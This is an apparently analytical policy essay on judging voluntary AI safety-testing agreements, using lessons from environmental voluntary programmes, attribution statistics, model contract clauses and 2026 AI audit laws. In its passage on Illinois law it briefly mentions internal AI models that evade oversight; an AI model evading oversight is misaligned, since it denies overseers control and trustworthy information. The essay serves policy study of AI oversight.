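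Environmental agencies have run voluntary programmes for decades, and researchers have repeatedly found that the first estimates of the programmes' success were too high. Harrison distinguishes three standards for such estimates. The easiest requires only measuring how much has changed since some earlier year. A stricter standard requires estimating how much of that change the programme caused, and the strictest also requires judging whether another policy would have achieved more. Agencies tend to meet the easiest standard but describe the result as if they had met a stricter one.

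The best-known example is the 33/50 programme of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). In 1991 the EPA asked companies to cut their releases and transfers of 17 toxic chemicals by 33% by the end of 1992 and by 50% by the end of 1995. Companies could join by writing a letter that promised a reduction of any size. Only 13% of the companies the EPA contacted joined, but the programme reached both targets a year early, and by 1995 releases and transfers had fallen by 55%. The table shows how that figure changes under stricter ways of counting, using the EPA data that Harrison analysed.

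| Way of counting | Reduction by 1995 |
|---|---|
| All companies, since 1988 | 55% |
| All companies, since 1990 | 47% |
| Participants' cuts only, as a share of all 1990 releases | 32% |
| Participants' cuts beyond the non-participants' rate, as a share of all 1990 releases | 11% |

The EPA used 1988 as its starting year because it was the latest year with data, so the 55% included cuts that companies made before the programme existed. It also included cuts by companies that never joined. Between 1990 and 1995, participants reduced their releases by 55% and non-participants by 36%. Participants accounted for roughly 58% of all releases, so their extra 19 percentage points give the 11% in the last row.

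Even 11% is probably too high an estimate of the programme's own contribution. Harrison concludes that the true figure was lower, without claiming to know exactly what it was. Companies that already planned large cuts had a strong reason to join, because they could take credit for them. Large polluters were especially likely to join, and they were also under the most pressure from a separate law that made them publish their releases. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty to protect the ozone layer, also put pressure on companies to cut two of the 17 chemicals, which accounted for 27% of the reductions after 1990.

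Several organisations had reached similar conclusions earlier. Mazurek reports in *Government-Sponsored Voluntary Programs for Firms* that the US General Accounting Office (GAO) credited non-participants with about 38% of the reductions, while the EPA credited them with about 26%. The research organisation INFORM found that 31% of participants had started cutting before 1991. The GAO wanted the EPA to count only reductions made after 1991, which lowers the total cut by 1994 from 757 million pounds to 204 million. Mazurek gives the resulting decline as 27% or 28%, but her quantities imply that 1991 releases were around 940 million pounds, which would make it about 22%. All of these figures are far below the 51% that the EPA's method gave for 1994.

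Self-selection can also make a programme look less effective than it is. Harrison cites an argument from research on energy conservation that people may join a programme because they have the most to gain from its help, and would have done worse than non-participants without it. An AI developer with weak safeguards and a small safety team might sign a testing agreement for that reason. Comparing that developer with a stronger one outside the agreement would then understate how much the testing helped.

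Counting participants can mislead too. The EPA's Green Lights programme encouraged organisations to install efficient lighting. The GAO found that 593 of the programme's 2,308 participants, or 26%, made, sold or installed lighting products and would probably have upgraded anyway. But those companies contributed only about 6% of the emission reductions that the EPA claimed, so excluding them hardly changes the programme's result. A similar check on a testing agreement would consider both the number and the seriousness of the doubtful fixes.

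Accounting for severity can reverse a result. In Canada, the on-site pollutant releases that companies reported fell 30% by weight between 1993 and 1998. When Harrison and a colleague adjusted the figures for toxicity, the fall became a 9% rise. A developer could likewise fix nine trivial flaws, introduce a dangerous one, and truthfully announce that its model has eight fewer flaws.

### Five obstacles to attribution

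In *Attributing Benefits to Voluntary Programs*, Boyd and Manson (2011) studied how the EPA could better evaluate its voluntary programs. They describe five obstacles to a proper statistical comparison, all of which also affect testing agreements.

| Obstacle | How it could arise in AI testing |
|---|---|
| Participants differ from others beforehand | Developers with large safety teams sign first |
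| Other causes act at the same time | A lawsuit prompts the same safeguard that a tester recommended |
| Participants get different help and want different results | One developer gets three days of cyber testing, another three months on biology |
| The programme has no clear starting date | Testers advise a developer informally before the first test |
| Benefits spread to outsiders | A developer outside the agreement copies a tester's published method |

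Anthropic's work with the two institutes began as "initial consultations" and only gradually became continuing access, so an evaluator would struggle to pick a start date for a before-and-after comparison.

Boyd and Manson recommend three levels of analysis, and a small programme may need only the first. The evaluator first asks whether the programme encourages something that companies lack sufficient reason to do themselves. Next, the evaluator lists what the government did and what followed, and checks whether the two plausibly connect. If the data allow, the evaluator then compares results over time or between groups.

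The first level helps sort the fixes of 2025. OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to repair a flaw that let strangers impersonate its customers. A developer has less to gain from blocking a biological attack whose victims may never have used its product. Other things being equal, fixes to biological safeguards are therefore more likely to be additional, although fear of lawsuits or bad publicity may also motivate the developer to make them.

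Interviews can also provide evidence of whether a programme caused the changes its participants made. More than half of the participants interviewed about one EPA waste programme said they had already been considering the changes they made under it. Some added that the programme had sped up the work or protected it from budget cuts. Sorting changes into only "caused by the programme" and "would have happened anyway" leaves out these partial effects.

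### Comparing changes between developers

If the same test is available for several developers, an evaluator can compare how much each improved. Suppose that, on a standard test run before and after an agreement begins, the average number of flaws per model falls from 10 to 6 among signatories and from 12 to 9 among other developers.

A supporter might claim that the agreement removed four flaws per model. But the other developers removed three without signing anything. If the signatories would also have removed three, the agreement accounts for one flaw at most. Economists call this a difference-in-differences comparison:

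(10 − 6) − (12 − 9) = 1

The estimate depends on the assumption that both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, which an evaluator can partly check with earlier data. Suppose that in the year before the agreement, the average number of flaws fell from 13 to 10 among the future signatories and from 14 to 12 among the others. The signatories were already removing one more flaw than the others, and that difference would account for the whole estimate.

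The result also depends on whether "the same trend" means the same drop in number or in percentage. The other developers' average fell by three flaws, or 25%. The limit of one flaw holds only if the signatories' average would also have fallen by three without the agreement. If it would have fallen by 25%, from 10 to 7.5, the agreement would account for 1.5 flaws. An evaluator should decide which version is more plausible before seeing the results, or report both.

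Spillovers to non-signatories make the comparison understate the agreement's effect. Suppose the non-signatories removed three flaws from each model, one of them by using a testing method that UK AISI published. Without the agreement, they would have removed only two. If the signatories would also have removed only two, the agreement removed two flaws from each of their models and one from each non-signatory model, but the comparison still gives an effect of only one.

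Something like this may have happened in a voluntary programme to encourage coal ash reuse. Boyd and Manson describe a 2008 study by Ian Lange, who found that reuse rose significantly when the programme began but did not differ between participants and others. Non-participants near participants did better, which suggests that the practice spread. But neighbours also share state regulations and local pressure, so location is only indirect evidence of spillovers.

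There are also very few frontier developers. With five signatories among eight developers, only 56 different groups of five could have been the signatories:

(8 × 7 × 6) / (3 × 2 × 1) = 56

An evaluator can calculate the gap for each of the 56 groupings to see how unusual the actual gap is. Suppose the signatories' flaw counts fell by 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1, and the others' by 4, 3 and 2. The averages are still four and three. In 18 of the 56 groupings, or 32%, the gap is at least one flaw. Assigning the signatures at random would therefore produce a gap this large about a third of the time.

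The strongest possible pattern is that every signatory improves more than every non-signatory. Only one of the 56 possible groupings (1.8%) would produce it. If one non-signatory improves more than two of the signatories, the figure rises to about 7% when the evaluator compares ranks. Even the strongest pattern would rule out only luck, not self-selection.

Random assignment would solve that problem, but Boyd and Manson point out that nobody can randomly assign companies to a voluntary programme. A tester could still randomise which models it examines within an agreement. If developers submit 20 models and the tester has time to examine only ten in depth, it could draw the ten at random and later run the same short test on the released versions of all 20. Developers might apply what they learned to the other ten models, so the result would probably understate the effect of in-depth testing,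 but self-selection would no longer distort it.

### Judging one fix from the records

With so few developers, the history of a single fix may be more informative than a comparison of averages. Evaluators of England's Public Health Responsibility Deal, which began in 2011, had to work roughly this way. Food and drink companies and other organisations signed voluntary pledges, such as reducing salt, and published delivery plans and progress reports. Cécile Knai, Mark Petticrew and colleagues at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine used those documents to judge whether the deal had probably caused each action. They concluded that many of the food companies' actions were probably already under way. These judgements relied on what the companies chose to report, and were harder to make when a company left out when an action began.

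Asking the company may not help much. Harrison notes that companies trying to avoid regulation want to convince the government that they would keep improving without it. An AI developer could have a motive to distort its answer in either direction. Crediting the tester makes voluntary agreements look effective, while claiming that its own staff had already found the flaw makes the developer look competent. Records from the time are usually better evidence than what the developer says.

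Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that a test caused a certain fix. They then find a message in which an engineer opens a repair ticket and cites the tester's report. If the test caused the fix, such a message would exist with a probability of 0.8, because people don't always write down their reasons. If the test did not cause it, the probability is only 0.1. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the test caused the fix is now

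(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.40 / 0.45 = 0.89

This assumes that the evaluator searched the records, or at least chose which ones to read. If the developer wants to credit the tester and picks the records itself, it can look for any message that mentions the report. One may exist even if the engineers had started the repair weeks earlier, because somebody may have pasted the report into an old ticket. Suppose this raises the 0.1 to 0.4. The result drops to

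(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.40 / 0.60 = 0.67

The same message is much weaker evidence when the developer selected it. The starting belief also matters, as the table shows.

| Belief before seeing the message | After, if the evaluator searched the records | After, if the developer chose the record |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| 0.8 | 0.97 | 0.89 |

A sceptic who starts at a probability of 0.2 would still doubt the claim after seeing a message that the developer chose. In older programmes, so many participants were already planning what they later did that starting much above 0.5 probably needs a specific justification.

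A failed search is also evidence. If the evaluator has full access and finds no such message, the chance that the test caused the fix falls from 0.5 to 0.18, because someone would probably have written one if the test had caused the fix.

Further records help only if they are reasonably independent. A second record as strong as the first, such as a sealed list of known flaws that doesn't include this one, would raise the probability from 0.89 to 0.98. But a ticket and an email that the same engineer wrote on the same afternoon are close to one piece of evidence, and an evaluator who counts them as two will be too confident.

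Messages of this kind mostly show why the developer made the repair when it did. OpenAI repaired two flaws in ChatGPT Agent within a day of the report, which is good evidence that the report prompted the repair, because OpenAI would rarely happen to fix the same two flaws that day for another reason. But the timing doesn't show whether another researcher would have reported the flaws a month later.

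Other flaw reports the developer has received can give a rough idea of how likely someone else was to find the same flaw. Suppose outsiders reported 50 flaws that the developer left open for at least three months, and other people independently reported ten of them within those three months. The chance that someone else would have found a typical flaw in that time is then about 20%. Companies that pay outsiders for reporting flaws should have the records to calculate this. A flaw that took CAISI's combination of skills to exploit would presumably be less likely than average to be found, and a simple one more likely.

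## Decide whether to renew, rewrite or replace the agreement

If the agreement's terms are sound and both sides kept them, the parties can renew it. If the terms are vague or incomplete, the parties can rewrite them, provided the developer will accept stricter ones. If the developer refuses, or if the untested models belong to companies that never signed, better wording won't fix the problem, and the government needs a law or some other form of pressure.

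| What the evaluator found | What to change |
|---|---|
| Nobody can tell whether the developer did its duty | Give each duty a number, a date and a definition |
| Records are missing or out of reach | Set retention periods and access rights before the first test |
| The developer could pick a lenient tester | Draw testers from a pool and pay them from a common fund |
| Nobody can tell which fixes the testing caused | Have the developer log the flaws it knows about before testing starts |
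| The developer can block a bad report or leave before it appears | Fix what the tester will publish, and require notice of withdrawal |

The right remedy can depend on why a developer fell short. Suppose testers saw only four of a developer's seven covered models. If the developer honestly read "major model" more narrowly than the tester did, defining the term would probably solve the problem. If it deliberately held back its three strongest models, a definition would make another breach easier to prove but would not prevent it.

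### Five model clauses

These clauses are for an invented agreement, and real parties would want to negotiate every number. The first clause covers which models the developer hands over and when.

> The developer will give the tester every model that scores above 70% on the named test, at least 21 days before anyone outside the team that built the model uses it. If the developer changes the model afterwards, it will describe the change within two days, and the tester may test again.

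The wording includes models that never leave the company. Its main drawback for the developer is delay. A company that needs 14 days for its own tests could lose a week, though one that needs 21 would lose no time. The tester must have staff ready. Eight models a year would keep one team busy for 168 days, and the tester would need a second team if two models arrived in the same week. The parties would also have to review the 70% threshold regularly, because it could soon cover every model or miss a new kind of danger.

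> Both parties will keep the tested checkpoint, its settings, the test transcripts and the developer's usage logs for five years. The national audit office, or an evaluator it appoints, may read them on the developer's premises.

Storage is probably a small expense for a company that trains such models. Guarding an extra copy of the weights and handling users' personal data are larger burdens, and privacy law may require the developer to delete or mask that data sooner. The tester has to protect transcripts that may contain working attacks.

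> An outside body will draw a qualified tester at random for each test. Developers will pay fixed fees into a common fund each January, and the fund will pay the testers. A developer may object in writing to one tester per test because of a conflict of interest or a security risk. A second tester will repeat one test in five.

The repeat tests are needed because the Gujarat experiment never tried random assignment and central pay without back-checks. Brundage and colleagues estimated that a limited assessment would cost $300,000 to $600,000. At that price, ten tests a year would cost the fund $3 million to $6 million, and repeating two of them would add $600,000 to $1.2 million. Developers would have to vet testers they did not choose. Testers would have to learn unfamiliar systems and could not count on repeat business, though they would have less reason to please anyone. This is likely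 to be the hardest clause to get a developer to accept.

> Before each test, the developer will list the flaws it knows about, with a planned repair date for each, and give the tester a hash of the list. After the test, it will show the tester the list and answer every finding in writing within ten working days.

This clause costs little, but a developer's lawyers may dislike it more than the others. If the developer releases a model with a listed flaw and somebody gets hurt, the list would be good evidence that the developer knew about the flaw. The tester has to compare its findings with each entry on the list and dispute any vague entries.

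> Within 30 days of a model's release, or six months after the test if there is no release, the tester will publish the model's name and version, the test dates, the access it had, the number of serious findings and how many the developer fixed. The developer may remove only trade secrets and details that would help an attacker. Either party may leave with 90 days' public notice, but must first finish any test already under way.

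The developer risks bad publicity and lawsuits under this clause. The tester has to write a public report as well as a confidential one, and the developer's staff may be less forthcoming once they know the tester will publish. Charnock and colleagues suggest reducing the overhead of such terms with standard contract templates and a company liaison who coordinates the work.

Stricter terms may also drive developers away. Suppose all eight developers in an industry would sign a weak agreement that removes one serious flaw from each model, but only two would sign a strict agreement that removes three from each. The weak agreement would remove eight flaws in total, and the strict one would remove six. An evaluator who recommends all five clauses should therefore estimate which developers would still sign.

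### The argument over staying voluntary

The best argument for voluntary testing in 2026 is speed. Anthropic's chief executive promised embedded assessors in September, and METR's researchers had employee-level access by mid-October. In July, Illinois passed the first American law to require outside audits of AI developers, but the audits don't start until January 2028. Charnock and colleagues offer their recommendations as a starting point and want developers to begin embedded assessments now, which would be hard if everyone had to wait for a statute.

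Voluntary arrangements have also given testers access that few laws provide. Transformer pointed out that UK AISI has no direct regulatory powers, yet its findings appear in the system cards of both OpenAI and Anthropic. A developer that wants a tester's advice may explain its systems more freely if the tester can't fine it.

Supporters also value technical flexibility, because a law that names a particular test could be outdated before it takes effect. Senator Jerry McNerney's office promoted SB 813, his California law on AI auditors, as a "voluntary flexible framework". Other supporters mostly fear that rules would slow releases. President Trump warned voters not to "kill the Golden Goose" and told reporters he was seeing "tremendous self-policing", according to an Associated Press story that KSL carried in October. Founders and investors at a San Francisco technology event that month praised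 the same hands-off approach, partly because they expected it to raise profits.

The fear of delay is a weaker argument against mandatory testing than it first appears, because a 21-day test takes 21 days whether a contract or a law requires it. Voluntary testing is faster only when a developer skips the test, shortens it or releases the model before it ends, and critics object to voluntary testing because it allows these choices.

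The lack of a law can also cause delays. In their August letter, the five Democratic senators argued that the administration's "ad hoc and unpredictable approach" gave customers a reason to switch to Chinese models, because American models might suddenly become unavailable. MeriTalk reported that the senators wanted a statutory framework partly to make American companies more competitive. Developers that were subject to June's export controls may see some merit in this argument.

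David Robinson, who had recently resigned from a leading role on OpenAI's safety team, told the Associated Press that the White House accord was "no substitute for hard law". He noted that new generations of models arrive weeks apart, which is a reason for urgency but also a reason not to wait for a slow legislature. Sarah Myers West of the non-profit AI Now said that self-regulation had consistently "failed to work". That overstates the case against the testing agreements, because OpenAI fixed flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent. Her stronger criticism is that the accord lacks the specific guidelines on tests and transparency reports that companies accepted under Biden.

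The published terms don't penalise a developer for ignoring a finding or withdrawing after a bad one. Transformer noted that nobody in the federal government or at the frontier companies has to listen to CAISI. Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, said in the Associated Press story that companies can put undue pressure on evaluators they hire. His objection also applies to any law that lets developers hire their own auditors.

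Free riding is harder to observe. A developer that submits its models bears the cost and delay, while a rival that stays out can release sooner and still benefit if the others' good behaviour prevents regulation. Malackowski and Malackowski (2026) noted in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers* that Anthropic and OpenAI both backed the Illinois law. A plausible reason is that it also binds their competitors, though they may also have preferred a tolerable law to a harsher one later.

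### When voluntary programmes have worked

Older voluntary environmental programmes provide some evidence on this dispute. Coglianese and Nash (2016) reviewed research on them in *Motivating Without Mandates* and concluded that even those with detectable effects generally had small ones. A programme's total effect depends on how many companies join and how much each one changes as a result.

Voluntary programmes usually attract few companies. The EPA's flagship programme, Performance Track, had about 575 members at its peak in 2008, out of hundreds of thousands of eligible facilities. AI testing agreements may cover a larger share of eligible companies because there are few frontier developers. Five of them had agreements with CAISI by May 2026.

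A bigger worry is that joining a voluntary program may do little to improve a member's conduct. Facilities certified under ISO 14001, a private standard for environmental management, spent on average only one week less out of compliance with regulations than other facilities. The EPA's Inspector General found that some Performance Track members broke more rules and released more toxic chemicals than their sector's average. Participants in an Energy Department registry reported cutting greenhouse gases while their emissions rose. Government recognition can therefore reward the wrong companies, and a minister who praises a developer for signing a testing agreement takes a similar risk.

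Coglianese and Nash found that voluntary programmes appear to work best when there is a threat of regulation. Before launching the 33/50 programme, the EPA had announced plans to regulate most of the chemicals involved. Companies also made larger cuts in states where more people belonged to environmental groups, perhaps because regulation seemed more likely there. Those states may differ in other ways, so the comparison is suggestive at best. Even with that threat, the programme itself probably achieved much less than the EPA claimed.

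Some voluntary agreements have succeeded. Chile negotiated agreements with several industries to improve compliance with existing rules. Researchers credit their success to clear targets and deadlines, monitoring by trade associations, sanctions and a fairly robust regulatory system. Mexico tried a voluntary programme with its tanneries because its regulation was weak, and the same weakness undermined the programme. An AI testing agreement that exists only because the government has no legal powers looks more like the Mexican case.

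Bryden and colleagues reached similar conclusions from a broader set of policies in *Voluntary agreements between government and business*. They reviewed 47 studies of 36 agreements, on subjects such as tobacco advertising and energy use. Agreements with substantial sanctions, or with credible monitoring combined with publicity, seemed most likely to work. The review also recommends ambitious, clearly defined targets with deadlines and a baseline. Some of the most effective agreements carried such heavy penalties for not participating that the reviewers doubted they were voluntary.

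Bryden and colleagues call their conclusion about sanctions and monitoring tentative, and they did not grade the quality of the studies. They also found little evidence on whether voluntary agreements work better than compulsory rules. Their examples are still useful warnings. Under a British agreement on alcohol labels, only 15% of labels complied, against a target of 50%, mainly because some large producers did not join. When South Africa's tobacco companies agreed to stop advertising on television, they advertised far more on radio, which reached more people. An AI developer might similarly submit its public models to testers while moving riskier work to internal models.

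### How a threat of law affects the bargain

In 1998, the economists Kathleen Segerson and Thomas Miceli modelled the role of legal threats in voluntary agreements. As Coglianese and Nash summarise it, companies will do more voluntarily as regulation becomes more likely. A voluntary deal also saves both sides money, though it may protect the public less than a law would.

A simplified version shows why. Suppose a law would require 30 days of testing per model, at a cost to the developer of $1 million a day. Voluntary testing costs only $0.8 million a day because the developer has more say over the methods. Let p be the probability that the law passes if there is no agreement. The developer's expected cost without one is then $30 million × p, so it will agree to v days of testing only if

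0.8v ≤ 30p, or v ≤ 37.5p

The government values each day of testing at $2 million, and the law would cost it $10 million to pass and run. Refusing the deal is worth p × (60 − 10), or 50p, in millions of dollars. If the agreement costs the government nothing to run, it will accept v days if

2v ≥ 50p, or v ≥ 25p

| Chance of a law (p) | Fewest days the government accepts | Days to expect from refusing a deal | Most days the developer accepts |
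|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 6 | 7.5 |
| 0.4 | 10 | 12 | 15 |
| 0.8 | 20 | 24 | 30 |

When p is 0.4, the two sides could agree on anything from 10 to 15 days of testing. A government that negotiates well could get more than the average of 12 days it would expect from waiting for a law, and one that negotiates badly could get less. So the model doesn't show whether voluntary agreements are good policy, but it does imply that a government weakens its position by promising never to legislate. In December 2025, Trump signed an order aimed at blocking state AI rules. If companies believed it would work, it should have made them less willing to accept demanding terms. The Illinois law probably made them more willing.

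The first row is too pessimistic for AI, since a developer may want some outside testing for commercial reasons. The model also includes only one developer. If there were several, each would prefer that the others do enough to prevent a law. Coglianese and Nash mention some evidence of this in an American climate programme, where companies that joined late seem to have relied on the efforts of those that joined early.

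### What binding rules would change

A government that gives up on an agreement needs to know what a law would require instead. The table compares three American laws from 2026. None of their main duties was in force by late November.

| Law | Who chooses and pays the auditor | What the auditor may see | What becomes public | When it starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | All necessary materials, under the developer's security rules | A summary and a redacted report | Audits from January 2028 |
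| California SB 813 | Any company that wants an assessment, from state-designated bodies if it likes | No right of access | The state's criteria for those bodies | Criteria due by January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | No rule on who chooses; the audited company may pay | No right of access, but the report must list gaps | The auditor's details | January 2029 |

The Illinois law is the strictest of the three. It takes effect in January 2027, and its audit duty applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and only the state Attorney General can seek them. Even $3 million is at most 0.6% of a covered developer's annual revenue, so publicity may deter large companies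 more than the fine does.

DLA Piper (2026) reported that the auditor gets all necessary materials, much more than most testers have been able to demand. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* explains that the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted report and send both to the state within 30 days. Developers could then no longer withhold an unfavourable report, though redactions could still hide a good deal. The law also exempts some related information from freedom-of-information requests, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), so outsiders may not be able to get the full version from the state.

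However, the developer still hires the auditor. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that the auditor's pay can't depend on the results, but a lenient auditor could still hope for next year's contract. SB 315 improves access and publication but largely preserves the incentive that distorted Gujarat's audits.

The auditor checks whether the developer complies with the law, which mainly means writing a safety framework, following it and reporting on it. The framework has to describe how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but the audit clause does not require anyone to test a particular model before release. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* also requires the framework to cover risks from internal use, including models that evade oversight. Many agreements leave those risks out. But the law defines catastrophic risk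 partly by harm to more than 50 people, and the sexualised Grok images that Anneliese Dodds complained about would probably not qualify.

There may also be too few auditors. Malackowski and Malackowski argue that Illinois requires an audit by a profession that does not yet exist. The 18 months between the law's signing and the first audits should help, but if few firms qualify by then, developers and auditors may depend heavily on each other.

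California's SB 813 requires a state agency to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", which assess AI risks. Developers don't have to hire one. These organizations may charge the company they assess a market rate, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. They must report each year on their methods and funding, but not on what they found in any model.

A company can still use such an audit in court as relevant evidence, but it doesn't settle the case. An earlier draft presumed that a developer with a certified model had taken reasonable care, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). Legislators removed that presumption, which would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification and probably to look for a lenient certifier. They also dropped a proposed AI safety commission. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) still describes that commission in its summary,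 directly above the final text that omits it, so the statute itself is worth reading.

From 2029, AB 1405 requires auditors to join a public register before selling any audit that a company needs to comply with California law. Auditors must also keep their evidence for ten years and describe any material gaps in their access. A voluntary agreement could copy both of these rules immediately. AB 1405 also bans auditors from negotiating for a job with the company during an audit, which a member of METR's team did with Anthropic in November. An earlier version banned them from taking such a job for 12 months after the audit, but CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that legislators removed that ban.

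The finished report goes to the audited company, and AB 1405 doesn't require anyone to publish it. AB 1405 probably doesn't cover voluntary tests of a model's abilities, because it applies only to audits of the controls that state law requires. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that California's existing frontier AI law requires no independent audit. California will therefore register auditors without requiring frontier developers to hire them.

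Running the register may be expensive. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) reported an estimate of $5 million to $10 million a year for an earlier version of the bill. The upper figure equals CAISI's appropriation for 2026, though a government loan raised its total funding that year to about $15 million, according to Transformer. If 50 auditors split a $5 million bill through fees, each would pay $100,000, which could deter small non-profits.

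The European Union's rules come closer to mandatory model testing. Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them. This duty is binding, and companies can sign a voluntary code of practice to help show that they comply. According to Charnock and colleagues, the code's signatories must ensure that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations". The developer normally chooses and pays these evaluators. Under Article 92, the European Commission can also evaluate a model itself in certain cases, appoint independent experts to do so, and request access to the model, including its source code. These enforcement powers took effect in August 2026. Developers report to the Commission, but the code requires them to publish only summaries, and only when publication helps to assess or reduce the risks.

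The Commission's power to appoint experts is the clearest departure from voluntary testing, because the developer can neither choose them nor lawfully refuse them. The power is meant for use only when needed, so developers will probably still pick the evaluators for most tests. But knowing that the Commission can send its own experts gives developers a reason to pick credible evaluators.

American legislators have discussed several other options. A draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would make large developers hire federally licensed auditors, though Transformer noted that developers would not have to follow the auditors' recommendations. A smaller bill would write CAISI's role into law and raise its funding to $20 million while leaving its agreements voluntary. That could protect CAISI from political interference, but developers could still withhold models from it.

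A third proposal would attach legal benefits to the agreements. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), introduced in February, would shield a developer from liability for catastrophic harms that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, if it published certain safety documents. A suitable agreement with a federal agency would satisfy that condition. This would give developers a strong reason to sign, but also make a vague agreement valuable to them. An evaluator should insist on measurable duties before supporting such a bargain.

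None of the three American laws would fully replace a good testing agreement. A government that ended its agreements now would lose its early access to models and get no Illinois audit until 2028. It could instead renew them for a year at a time with the five clauses. It could then use what it learns about costs and delays to draft a law that covers model testing and stops developers from choosing their testers. If a developer rejects the clauses, its written reasons would help whoever drafts that law.
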